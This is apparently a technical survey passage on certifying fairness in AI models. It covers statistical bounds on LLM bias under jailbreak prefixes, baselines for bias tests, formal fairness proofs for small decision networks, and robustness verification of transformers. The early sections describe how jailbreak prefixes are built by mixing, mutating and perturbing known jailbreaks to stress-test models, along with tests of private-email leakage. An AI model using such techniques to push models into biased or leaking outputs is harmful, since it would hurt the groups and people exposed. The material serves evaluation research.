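### Bounds for nine models

Chaudhary and colleagues used three kinds of prefix:

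- *Random text* consists of 100 tokens drawn uniformly from the model's vocabulary.
- *Mixed jailbreaks* start from a well-known jailbreak. At each point between its instructions, a program inserts each instruction from another jailbreak with a probability of 20%. It then gives every token a 1% chance of being replaced at random.
- *Perturbed jailbreaks* add noise to the numbers that represent the jailbreak inside the model, which is possible only with open models.

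The researchers added text encouraging gender or racial bias to the original jailbreak. The certificates for the two kinds of jailbreak therefore measure how well a model resists instructions to be biased, rather than how biased it is in ordinary use.

The table shows results for 250 sentences about professions, each with a male and a female version. The first two numeric columns give the percentage of results the judge classified as unbiased, without a prefix and with the original jailbreak. The other columns give the average lower and upper bounds, also as percentages.

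| Model | No prefix | Original jailbreak | Random text | Mixed jailbreaks | Perturbed jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100.0 | 41.0 | 92–100 | 22–42 | 30–52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5 | 50.2 | 92–100 | 44–67 | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2 | 74.1 | 92–100 | 60–83 | – |
| GPT-4 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 92–100 | 80–96 | – |
| Vicuna 7B | 99.9 | 89.4 | 93–100 | 90–99 | 73–89 |
| Vicuna 13B | 99.7 | 99.8 | 93–100 | 93–100 | 92–100 |
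| Llama 2 7B | 99.8 | 99.8 | 92–100 | 92–100 | 93–100 |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.8 | 99.7 | 93–100 | 91–100 | 93–100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6 | 99.8 | 93–100 | 92–100 | – |

GPT-4's results best show why to test a distribution of attacks instead of a single one. It almost never failed with the original jailbreak, but its upper bound under the mixed jailbreaks averaged only 96%. The results also depend on the questions. On 48 statements of racial stereotypes, GPT-4 had bounds of 93–100% under mixed jailbreaks, and Mistral improved to 85–99%. Vicuna 13B, which did well on professions, had bounds of 71–92% under random text alone. All nine models are old, so these numbers are weak evidence about current ones.

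Each cell is an average of 250 separate certificates, not a 95% interval. At 95% confidence, up to about 12 of the 250 certificates could miss their true values, so any claim about the worst one needs to account for its having been picked from all 250.

Most of the upper rows' low bounds come from offensive answers, but some high bounds may come from refusals, since GPT-4, Claude and the Llama models often declined to respond, which counts as unbiased. A model can also pass the racial stereotype judge vacuously by agreeing with a stereotype about both groups, because the judge reports bias only when the model agrees about one group and not the other. The judge for professions partly prevents this by also flagging single completions that it rates as strongly biased. This check isn't relational, because it applies to one run at a time.

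### Random answers that look like bias

The stereotype judge compares one random answer from each arm, so it can flag a model that ignores race. Suppose the model agrees with a stereotype with probability q, whichever group the prompt names. The judge then flags a fraction 2q(1 − q) of pairs, those in which exactly one answer agrees. Without any prefix, Vicuna 13B passed on 88.7% of pairs. A model that ignored race and agreed with every stereotype 6% of the time would get the same score, because 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 is about 11.3%. The test therefore can't rule out that Vicuna was even-handed, though this doesn't show that it was.

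Comparing more groups makes it more likely that answers will differ by chance. If a model agrees at random half the time, two answers differ in 50% of cases, and three answers fail to all match in 75%. Chaudhary and colleagues found that Mistral's bounds under perturbed jailbreaks fell from 46–73% to 20–46% when they added Asian people to the comparison between black and white people. They attribute part of the fall to the judge being more likely to find a mismatch among three answers than between two.

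A tester can measure the noise by drawing two answers to the same prompt. Let p and q be the probabilities of agreement in the two arms. For a given pair of prompts:

- answers from different arms disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p);
- two answers from the same arm disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), depending on the arm;
- subtracting the average of the two same-arm rates from the rate between arms leaves (p − q)².

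The result is zero only if the two arms have the same probability of agreement, but squaring makes a moderate bias look small. If p = 0.60 and q = 0.50, the 10-point gap adds only 1 percentage point to the disagreement rate. Measuring a disagreement rate near 50% to within one point, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 pairs. Estimating p − q to within five points takes only about 750 answers per arm, so comparing the rates is usually better than counting mismatched pairs. Over many prompts, however, gaps in opposite directions can cancel when p − q is averaged, which averaging the squares avoids.

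### Writing certificates as programs

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for certificates of this sort. A Lumos program describes how to draw a random prompt, call the model and judge the result. A standard procedure then runs the program repeatedly and calculates the bounds. The program for counterfactual bias builds a jailbreak prefix and puts it in front of two sentences, one about a male engineer and one about a female engineer. It then calls the model on both and passes both answers to a judge. This is self-composition with random inputs, because it combines two runs of the model into one program with a single true-or-false result.

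The printed program specifies 1,000 samples, which would give an upper bound of 0.37% if none failed. *Lumos* reports no new bounds for bias and refers readers to the earlier study, but it does state the conditions for treating the samples as independent and identically distributed. A judge must evaluate each sample without any memory of earlier answers or use of stored responses, and the probabilities of its verdicts must stay the same throughout. The model under test must meet the same conditions, so the certificate is invalid if a company updates its model during the test.

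One of the new certificates in *Lumos* tests models that answer questions about driving scenes. Qwen2-VL was shown a clear road and asked whether a right turn was possible. With 200 samples per condition, the bounds on its rate of correct answers were 78–88% in clear weather and 3–10% in heavy rain. The correct answer was always yes, so with at least 90% confidence, the rate of yes answers fell by at least 68 percentage points. This is also a lower bound on the total variation distance between the answers in the two conditions. Certifying each condition separately can thus reveal a difference between distributions without comparing individual pairs. But in one of the failures printed in the paper, the model advised against turning because visibility was poor. A cautious driver might agree, so it is debatable whether rain should leave the answer unchanged.

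Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues also replaced sampled answers with Beaver, a tool that bounds the probability of a violation across all of a model's possible answers to a prompt. They tested whether models would reveal private email addresses under jailbreaks. One sampled answer per prompt gave bounds of 94–99% on the probability of a safe answer for both Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. With Beaver, the average bounds were 39–90% for Llama and 52–76% for Qwen. The researchers explain that the sampled answers reflect only the default sampling settings. Beaver works only if a violation early in an answer makes the whole answer a violation, and the privacy requirement concerns single runs. To extend Beaver to bias, a tester would need an event, such as a particular insult, whose probability could be bounded separately in each arm.

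### Prompts outside the distribution, judge errors and rare failures

A certificate covers only the distribution the tester sampled from. On the same questions, Mistral's bounds were 92–100% under random text and 22–42% under mixed jailbreaks. Random text includes every possible jailbreak of 100 tokens, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the probability of drawing any particular one is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁰. An attacker can keep using a prefix that works instead of drawing prefixes at random, and only a proof over all inputs could show that no such prefix exists.

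The total variation distance also bounds how much a certificate weakens on other prompts. If the distance between the distributions of tested and real prompts is δ, the failure rate on real prompts is at most δ higher, so a certified bound of 1% becomes 6% when δ is 5%. But δ is very hard to estimate, because real users rarely write exactly the same prompt as a tester.

Judge errors weaken the bounds further. On 490 pairs that humans also rated, the judge for professions flagged only half of the biased ones, although 93% of the pairs it flagged were biased. If it misses half of all biased pairs, a perfect record on 50 pairs bounds the true failure rate at 14%, not 7%. More samples don't help when most errors go in the same direction, although Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that combining many samples smooths out the judge's errors. They acknowledge that their bounds are probably too favourable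 to the models.

At a million conversations a day, even a failure rate just under 1% means almost 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would take about three million pairs without a failure. Even the 1% bound can be hard to establish when it is true. A model that fails on 0.5% of pairs has only a 22% chance of completing 300 pairs without a failure.

### Which baseline to use

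Even when a difference between the arms is too large to be due to chance, gender or race may not be the cause. Swapping "he" for "she" changes the wording as well as the gender, and models react to many wording changes. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that testers should compare the effect of a swap with the effect of a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens.

In their test on medical exam questions, they left out questions where gender mattered clinically and swapped the patient's gender in the rest. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of questions after the gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). For a 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.038).

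They also compared the two possible baselines, resampling and paraphrasing, on 100 descriptions of patients. They made four kinds of change, swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language, and asked two Llama models three yes-or-no questions about each patient. The resampling test works like this:

1. Draw ten answers to the original prompt and ten to the changed prompt.
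2. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of answers, and average it over the 100 patients.
3. For each patient, shuffle the 20 answers randomly between the two prompts and recalculate the average. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Count how often the shuffled answers diverge at least as much as the real ones.

The shuffling is necessary because ten answers are a small sample. If a model answers yes half the time under both prompts, the observed rates of yes answers will differ by about 18 percentage points on average. Averaging these absolute gaps over more patients doesn't bring the average to zero, so a tester who ignored chance would report a large effect for a model with no bias.

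Fourteen of the 24 combinations of change, question and model exceeded resampling noise. Only two of these, both for colourful language on the smaller model, also exceeded the paraphrase baseline on any measure. The gender swap exceeded resampling noise on two questions for the larger model but never exceeded the paraphrase baseline. Yang and colleagues caution that the tests use different statistics and that the paraphrase test is more demanding, so the choice of baseline doesn't explain the whole difference.

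The right baseline depends on the requirement. If the requirement is that a swap should not change the distribution of answers, the swap's effect should be compared with resampling noise. A patient who gets worse advice after the swap is no better off because a paraphrase could have had the same effect. The paraphrase baseline shows whether the model is more sensitive to gender than to wording in general. A developer needs to know this when choosing a remedy, because training a model to ignore gender may not help if it overreacts to every edit.

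The paraphrase comparison can also miss a consistent bias if it measures only the size of the changes. Yang and colleagues detected one by measuring direction as well. They asked Qwen3-32B whether 4,472 biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the subject's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing. But making the subject a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, and this shift was far too consistent to be chance.

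They did not run the directional test on DiscrimEval, the benchmark of yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals. On 70 scenarios, describing a person as black instead of white raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, multiplying the odds by about 2.7. None of the 14 demographic changes they tested had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase, but comparing only the size of effects can miss a consistent bias. Suppose paraphrases raise the log-odds by 1 in half of the scenarios and lower them by 1 in the other half, while changing the person's race raises them by 1 in every scenario. The changes are equally large, but only the change of race favours one group. A tester could detect this by checking whether the average signed change across scenarios differs from zero.

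## Fairness proofs for small decision networks

A statistical certificate does not rule out failures that the tester never sampled. Researchers have ruled out every failure in some much simpler models, small neural networks that read one row of a table and output a decision. The row might hold an applicant's age, income, gender and job, and the decision might be whether to lend them money. Most of this work uses the same few public datasets, which cover credit risk in Germany, incomes in a US census, customers of a Portuguese bank, and reoffending by defendants (the COMPAS dataset).

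### Two definitions of fairness

Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in 2012. It requires a model to treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

M(x) is the distribution of outcomes for person x, and D measures how far apart two such distributions are, for example by total variation distance. The other distance, d, measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task, and someone has to choose it. Verifiers usually take a simple special case, in which d is 0 for two people who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender. For a network f that always gives the same answer to the same input, with protected attribute a and other attributes z, this becomes

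f(z, a) = f(z, a′) for all z, a and a′

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares a person's outcome with the one they would have had as a member of another group:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the decision, A the group, X the person's other recorded attributes, and U the background factors that group membership does not affect. The notation A←a′ means setting the group to a′ and updating everything that would change as a result, which requires a causal model.

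Suppose a woman who earns $32,000 applies for a loan, and the causal model for income in thousands of dollars is 40 − 6w + u, where w is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Her u is therefore −2, so she would have earned $38,000 as a man.

| Rule for approval | Her application | Same income, listed as a man | Income she would have had as a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least 35 | Rejected | Rejected | Approved |
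| Income of at least 35, after adding 6 for women | Approved | Rejected | Approved |

In her case, the first rule passes when only the gender entry changes but fails the counterfactual comparison. The second rule does the reverse.

The first rule doesn't use gender at all. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) call the simple requirement overly simplistic because a developer can meet it in this way, by withholding the attribute from the network. Counterfactual fairness avoids this weakness, but its verdict depends on the causal model. If being a woman lowered income by only $2,000, the applicant would have earned $34,000 as a man, and the first rule would pass in her case.

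*NNV3* (2026), which presents a verification tool, uses "counterfactual fairness" for a test that changes only the sensitive attribute. This use of the term can mislead, because none of the proofs described below uses a causal model or establishes fairness in Kusner's sense, which requires one.

### Two copies and one question

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network decides whether to hire someone from an interview score s (1 to 5), gender g (0 for a woman, 1 for a man) and years of experience e (0 to 5):

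h₁ = max(0, 2s + 0.5g + 1.2e)

h₂ = max(0, −0.2s + 0.7g + 0.4e)

o = 0.2h₁ − h₂

The network recommends hiring if o is above 0. The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Self-composition turns the fairness requirement into one question for a solver:

1. Write the equations twice, with a prime on every variable in the second copy. The weights are fixed numbers, so both copies use the same ones.
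2. Link the inputs with s = s′, e = e′, g = 0 and g′ = 1, and keep each within its permitted range.
3. Add the opposite of the requirement, that one of o and o′ is above 0 and the other is not.
4. Ask whether any values satisfy all these conditions at once.

If the solver finds such values, they are a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, it has proved the network fair. It may also run out of time. In this example, s = 1 and e = 3 give a counterexample, because the woman scores 0.12 and the man with the same record scores −0.48. Anyone can confirm this by running the network twice.

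With only 30 pairs, a person could try them all and would find six violations. Trying every pair is impossible for the German credit data, where Kim and colleagues count over 435 trillion possible applicants. The solver's difficulty is instead the number of ReLU cases. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ cases, and two copies have up to 2²ⁿ. Two copies of a 50-neuron network have up to about 10³⁰ cases, so the solver has to rule out large groups of them together.

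Boetius and Leue generalize the construction by adding two small helper networks. The first takes one applicant and produces a version for each value of the protected attribute. The second takes the answers and computes a number that is negative exactly when they violate the requirement. For two scores o and o′, one such function is

max(min(o, o′), min(−o, −o′))

For the pair above it gives −0.12. Ordinary network layers can compute this function exactly, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, and the designer sets the weights by hand. Boetius and Leue prove that the combined network's output is at least 0 for every input exactly when the original network satisfies the hyperproperty. A verifier for one-run properties can therefore check the hyperproperty, provided it can handle the more complicated graph.

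The same construction covers other requirements, such as a limit K on how much the output may change per unit of change in the input, which has the same form as Dwork's definition. Boetius and Leue report no experiments, but they suggest using a verifier called α,β-CROWN. Kim and colleagues later ran it on two copies of a network merged into one. The verifier found counterexamples within seconds, but Kim and colleagues judged it ineffective at certifying fairness.

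*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) also uses a doubled network, but to test for violations by following different paths through its neurons. A search that finds none proves there are none only if the encoding is exact and the search covers every path.

### One person or every possible person

A check around one person tests whether changing a particular applicant's gender could change the decision. If nothing else may vary, two ordinary runs are enough. A proof becomes useful when other inputs may also vary, for example income by up to $500, because there are then too many variants of the applicant to try. One copy of the network is enough for this check, as Boetius and Leue explain for the similar case of robustness. The decision for the original applicant is already known, so the solver only has to look for a variant that gets a different decision.

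*NNV3* reports checks of this kind on the census data. The tool verified fairness for 87% to 89% of the people it checked, in under 0.8 seconds each, when only the sensitive attribute could change. That share fell as the tolerance for changes in other attributes grew. These results don't cover people outside the regions checked.

Checking fairness over all inputs requires two copies of the network, because both of the people being compared can vary. A proof then covers future applicants as well as past ones. It also covers kinds of people who hardly exist, and a network can fail the check because of them. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) gives a counterexample from the census data in which two 89-year-olds who both work 59 hours a week get different predictions.

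### Restricting the claim to confident predictions

Adding a tolerance to a check over all inputs causes a problem. Suppose a man and a woman whose incomes differ by at most $100 must always get the same decision. A woman on $30,000 must then match a man on $30,100, who must match a woman on $30,200, and so on up the scale. Only a network that gives the same answer at every income can meet this requirement. The same kind of chain makes "close enough" an awkward relation between free-text answers.

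Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, break the chain by requiring agreement only when the network is confident about at least one of the two people:

cond(x, x′, ε) ∧ conf(f(x)) > κ → class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

For fairness, cond holds when x and x′ differ in the sensitive attribute and their other attributes are within the tolerances ε. The confidence, conf, is the probability the network assigns to its predicted class, and κ is a threshold. A good network should have low confidence near the border between approval and rejection, so a change of decision there does not count as a violation.

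This exemption makes more sense for robustness than for fairness. Gender is most likely to change the decision for borderline applicants, and a bank has to decide about them too.

Confidence comes from the softmax function, which turns the network's n final scores into probabilities, e^{zᵢ} / Σⱼ e^{zⱼ}. Athavale and colleagues used a solver called Marabou, which accepts only functions made of straight pieces, so they approximated softmax in three steps:

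1. Rewrite it exactly as σ(zᵢ − ln Σ_{j≠i} e^{zⱼ}), where σ is the logistic function.
2. Replace the logarithm with a bound based on the largest rival score, m. Its true value lies between m and m + ln(n − 1).
3. Replace the curve of σ with 35 line segments that are off by at most δ = 0.005.

They prove that the approximate confidence is too low by at most

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ

To certify a network at threshold κ, one runs the solver at κ minus the approximation's error bound. The approximation can then produce a false counterexample but not a false proof. Without its small 2δ term, the bound is 0 for two outputs, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. The argument also requires an approximate confidence above 0.5, so with ten outputs the method can no longer certify any threshold. Athavale and colleagues limit their method to between two and five outputs. For a vocabulary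 of 32,000 tokens, the bound would be about 0.99.

They trained networks with up to 50 neurons and obtained these results for fairness:

| Data | Attribute | Threshold κ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Gender | 0.5 | Proved | 10 seconds |
| German credit | Age | 0.5 | Proved | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | Refuted | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Refuted | 18 seconds |
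| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Refuted | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved | 171 minutes |

With two possible outputs, the class the network picks always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the German credit proofs cover almost everyone. But that network was only 71% accurate. About 70% of the people in the data are good risks, so a network that approved everyone would be nearly as accurate and perfectly fair.

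The COMPAS network has three outputs, so the approximation matters. When Athavale and colleagues ran the real network on the solver's counterexample, its confidence was 0.969. The network is therefore fair at thresholds above 0.999 and unfair at thresholds below 0.969, but its fairness between them is undecided. They also acknowledge that a network with low confidence can pass vacuously. A network whose confidence never exceeded 0.999 would pass at that threshold however it treated people.

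### Twenty-five networks and no complete proof

Biswas and Rajan tried to verify the requirement without a confidence threshold on 25 networks with up to 300 hidden neurons. They found 16 of these on Kaggle, a site where data scientists share their work. When they gave the doubled networks straight to a solver, it decided only one of them within 30 hours. Their tool, Fairify, makes the problem smaller first:

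1. It divides the possible inputs into boxes, such as ages 80 to 89 combined with 51 to 60 working hours. There were 201 boxes for German credit, 510 for the bank data and 16,000 for the census data.
2. Within each box, it calculates the range of every neuron and removes those that always output 0. This leaves the network's decisions in that box unchanged.
3. It gives the solver 100 seconds to find a counterexample in the box or rule one out.
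4. If the solver fails, it also removes neurons that stayed inactive in 1,000 simulated runs, and tries again.

The last step may change the network's decisions, so any resulting proof holds only for the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest that developers deploy the reduced network instead of the original.

After 30 minutes per network, Fairify had found counterexamples for 19 networks and left 6 undecided. With twice the time and smaller boxes, it found counterexamples for three more. It proved none of the 25 networks fair. The paper describes the first 19 as "verified", but uses the word to mean that the solver reached an answer.

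Fairness is easier to refute than to prove, because a refutation needs only one counterexample in one box, while a proof must cover every box. Some of the refuted networks were fair over most of their inputs. For one German credit network with 10 hidden neurons, the solver proved 199 of the 201 boxes and found counterexamples in the other two. Developers can also limit the check in advance to certain people, such as those with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate.

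### Measuring how much of the input space is fair

Kim and colleagues calculate the share of possible inputs they can prove fair. Their tool, FairQuant, works out a range for the score in each copy of the network. In the hiring example, the ranges over all applicants are −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both ranges include 0, so the result is undecided.

The tool then splits the inputs on the interview, the attribute that affects the score most. For interview scores of 4 and 5, the ranges are 1.49 to 2.65 and 1.0 to 2.36. Everyone with those interview scores gets hired, so 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%, are fair. A further split shows that the six pairs with an interview score of 3 are fair too. The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones, but they never leave out a possible score, so the errors can only increase the share of pairs left undecided.

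Kim and colleagues tested the 25 networks from Fairify and seven more that they trained on the COMPAS data. Four of the seven were larger than any of the Fairify networks. All 32 runs finished within the 30-minute limit.

| Data | Networks | Attributes | Hidden neurons | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 8 | 16 | 18–300 | 84–96% | 0% | 4–16% | 0.4–71 seconds |
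| German credit | 5 | 20 | 9–124 | 33–99.8% | 0% | 0.2–67% | 0.3–32 seconds |
| Census | 12 | 13 | 10–200 | 19–91% | 0% | 9–81% | 0.9 seconds to 8 minutes |
| COMPAS | 7 | 6 | 24–10,000 | 97–98% | 2–3% | 0% | 0.01–101 seconds |

FairQuant found counterexamples for every network, so again none was fair for everyone. The "proved unfair" column still contains zeros because an input region counts as unfair only if every pair in it is a violation. The tool leaves a small region undecided once it has found one counterexample there.

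The number of neurons does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. Verifying the network with 10,000 neurons took 101 seconds and decided every input, probably because the data have only six attributes and therefore few combinations to separate. Verifying a census network with 128 neurons took four minutes and left 81% of inputs undecided.

A high share proved fair can also be a sign that a network satisfies the fairness property vacuously. The two German credit networks with over 99% proved fair were right 71% and 69% of the time, about the same as approving everyone. The most accurate German credit network was right 75% of the time but had only 58% proved fair.

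These percentages count every combination of attributes equally, including unlikely ones, so they aren't shares of real applicants. Kim and colleagues say the method could use a realistic distribution instead. If a developer only wants the failure rate, sampling is often more informative. Running 10,000 random pairs through the census network that was 81% undecided would estimate its failure rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. A proof adds more only where it covers a whole region that someone cares about.

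### Tracking the difference and training for fairness

Calculating a separate range for each copy ignores that the two applicants are nearly identical. Some newer methods also calculate the range of the difference between the copies at each neuron. In the hiring network, changing the applicant from a woman to a man always adds 0.5 to the sum inside h₁ and 0.7 to the sum inside h₂. The first sum is always positive, so h₁ rises by exactly 0.5, while h₂ rises by between 0 and 0.7. The man's score is therefore between 0.6 lower and 0.1 higher than the woman's. With only the two separate ranges for the whole network, his score could be anywhere from 3.44 lower to 2.57 higher.

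In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further by splitting hard problems according to whether such a difference is positive or negative. On a set of 817 problems, this solved more, and solved them faster, than splitting on the neurons of a single copy. The problems concern robustness in aircraft collision avoidance and image recognition, so they don't show how well the method would work for fairness.

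Developers can also try to build fairness in from the start. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) start with a network that a verifier has proved fair, then train it with updates designed to keep it fair. A network with all its weights set to 0 is fair because it gives everyone the same answer, but it is hard to train. They suggest tiny random weights instead, and use a verifier to check that the network is fair before training. Proving fairness is much easier at that stage because the network doesn't yet have to be accurate.

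### From tables to text

The two-copy question also applies to language models, because a language model's next-token probabilities are the output of a fixed network. In principle, a verifier could duplicate the model, link two prompts and look for a pair with different results, but this would take far more computation than it does for a small decision network. Specifying which prompts to link is the harder part.

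In a table, gender is one column, and a solver can change it while holding everything else fixed. In a loan request letter, gender may show in the writer's first name, a mention of "my husband" or membership of a women's football club, and race may show in a name, a dialect or the letter's topic. If only the name is changed, the other clues can contradict it. To change them all, we have to decide which details of the person's life would have been different, and causal models are designed to help with that.

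Defining the set of valid inputs is another obstacle. For tabular data, it is a list of ranges, such as 1 to 100 working hours a week, but nobody has a comparable description of every reasonable loan request in English. The set of all token sequences up to a given length is exactly defined, but nearly all of them are gibberish, and a gibberish counterexample would matter even less than the ones involving working 89-year-olds. Biswas and Rajan also say that verifying models trained on natural language would require a different approach.

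Fixing the wording of the prompt restores much of the precision. Suppose a bank gives a language model prompts of the form "The applicant is a 40-year-old woman who earns $32,000", with the details filled in from a table, and reads only the probabilities of "approve" and "reject". R and the set of valid inputs are then as exact as for a small network. If the bank samples the decision from these probabilities, S has to limit the difference between the approval probabilities instead of comparing two labels. A proof would cover every row the table could hold, but not letters that applicants write themselves. The bank could also meet the requirement without a solver by leaving gender out of the prompt, but gender could still affect the decision through income.

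## The cost of proving invariance for a transformer

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than the small neural networks that make loan decisions. Researchers have nevertheless proved invariances for small transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. They usually prove that changing a word slightly, or replacing it with a synonym, does not change the label. As with a fairness check around one applicant, a verifier needs only one copy of the network.

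In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented what they believe was the first method for proving invariance for a transformer. A transformer first converts each word into an embedding, and the method lets the embeddings of one or two words move anywhere within a distance ε of their original positions, instead of working with synonyms directly. If the label stays the same throughout this region, no word whose embedding lies inside it can change the label.

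### How bounds pass through a layer

In the attention step of each layer, every position in the text gathers information from other positions. The layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v for each position, each of which is a list of numbers. The output at position i is then

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

aᵢⱼ = e^{sᵢⱼ} / Σₗ e^{sᵢₗ}

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of a query. The score sᵢⱼ determines how much position i reads from position j. The second line applies softmax to the scores to get weights, and the output is a weighted average of the values. A feed-forward network with ReLUs then processes each position separately.

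For a single perturbed word with embedding x, the method of Shi and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Let x be any point within ε of the original embedding x₀.
2. For each number that the network computes, find two linear functions of x, one that never exceeds the number and one that never falls below it.
3. At linear steps, such as computing the queries, combine these functions using the network's weights. This adds no new error.
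4. At curved steps, such as the exponential, put one straight line below the curve and one above it, over the range the input can take.
5. At the end, take the lower function for the score of the original label minus the score of the other label. If this function is a·x + b, its smallest value within Euclidean distance ε of x₀ is

a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖

If the result is above 0, the label can't change. If it is below 0, either some permitted change alters the label or the bounds are too loose to rule that out. Repeating the calculation with different values of ε gives the largest radius the method can certify.

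### Products and division

The product of a query and a key is hard to bound because both can depend on the word that changes. Suppose moving the word by an amount t between −1 and 1 gives q = 1 + t and k = 1 − t. The product is 1 − t², which never exceeds 1. But a verifier that uses only the ranges of q and k, each from 0 to 2, has to allow for every combination of values in those ranges. The two natural planes that bound the product from above are 2q and 2k. These equal 2 + 2t and 2 − 2t, and each reaches 4.

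Shi and colleagues always used the same one of these two planes. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) instead uses a weighted average of the two, which is (1 − α)·2q + α·2k in this example. With α = ½, the average equals 2 for every t, which halves the bound but is still twice the true maximum. The paper's tool, BuFFeT, has a fast version that sets α to 0 or 1 for each product by a simple rule, and a slow version that searches for good values between 0 and 1.

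Either plane can exceed the product of q and k by as much as the width of q's range times the width of k's range. This maximum error is small when ε is small, but doubling both widths quadruples it. Each score is a sum of many such products, and their errors widen the ranges that enter the next layer.

Softmax causes a similar problem because each score affects both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Suppose a position attends to two words, with one score between −1 and 1 and the other fixed at 0. The weight on the first word then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If a verifier bounds the top and the bottom separately, the top is at most 2.72 and the bottom at least 1.37, which gives an upper bound of 1.99 on the weight, although no weight can exceed 1. Shi and colleagues use linear functions of x, which keep some of the connection between top and bottom. Their bounds are much better as a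 result, but their method still handles the division as a separate product.

In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) found the best possible bound for a verifier that knows only the range of each score. They proved that the largest output occurs when the words with the highest values have their highest scores and all other words have their lowest. For 32 words, this leaves 33 combinations to check instead of about 4.3 billion (2³²). They tested the method on small image classifiers with attention. Any tighter bound has to use the fact that the scores and values all depend on the same input.

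*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) gives an example of how much precision a verifier can lose by bounding one operation at a time. Standard transformers rescale the numbers at each position using their variance. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 768 numbers per position. If these numbers move by a total distance ρ, the part of the variance that depends on ρ² is at most ρ²/768. Bounding each number separately treats all of them as if they could move the full distance at once, which gives a bound 767 times as large. Shi and colleagues removed this rescaling from their classifiers to get tighter bounds, with little effect on accuracy, and Liu and colleagues did the same in their standard models.

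### What the provers achieved

Shi and colleagues verified classifiers with up to three layers, four attention heads per layer and 256 numbers per position. For each classifier, they took ten reviews of at most 32 words and allowed one word's embedding to vary. They also tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement to find the nearest one that changed the label. The table gives average distances.

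| Reviews | Layers | Certified radius | Distance to the nearest word that changes the label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses (Yelp) | 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Businesses (Yelp) | 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Businesses (Yelp) | 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| Films (SST) | 1 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| Films (SST) | 2 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| Films (SST) | 3 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

With three layers, a simpler method that tracks only a range for each number certified a radius of less than a billionth.

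In the deeper classifiers, the nearest word that changes the label is about as far away as in the shallower ones, but the certified radius is much smaller. This suggests that the bounds get looser with depth, but it isn't conclusive, because the deeper classifiers may be more sensitive at points in the region that don't correspond to any word. Ataei notes more generally that without a guarantee on how loose a bound is, we can't tell whether a weak certificate is due to a loose bound or a fragile model.

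Shi and colleagues considered BERT too difficult to verify tightly with the methods of the time. In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues introduced DeepT, which Liu and colleagues describe as faster and more precise. DeepT represents the possible values as zonotopes, in which each number is a central value plus multiples of shared noise terms. The shared terms record which numbers move together.

Liu and colleagues verified classifiers with up to six layers, with eight heads and 512 numbers per position, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. They ran 140 tasks on each of ten classifiers, perturbing one word per task. The slow version of BuFFeT certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the older method's on the six-layer classifiers, and up to about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. With one layer, the radii differed little. The table shows the average time in seconds to find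 the largest certified radius on film reviews, using two graphics processors.

| Classifier | Shi and colleagues | BuFFeT, fast | BuFFeT, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |

### From embeddings to synonyms

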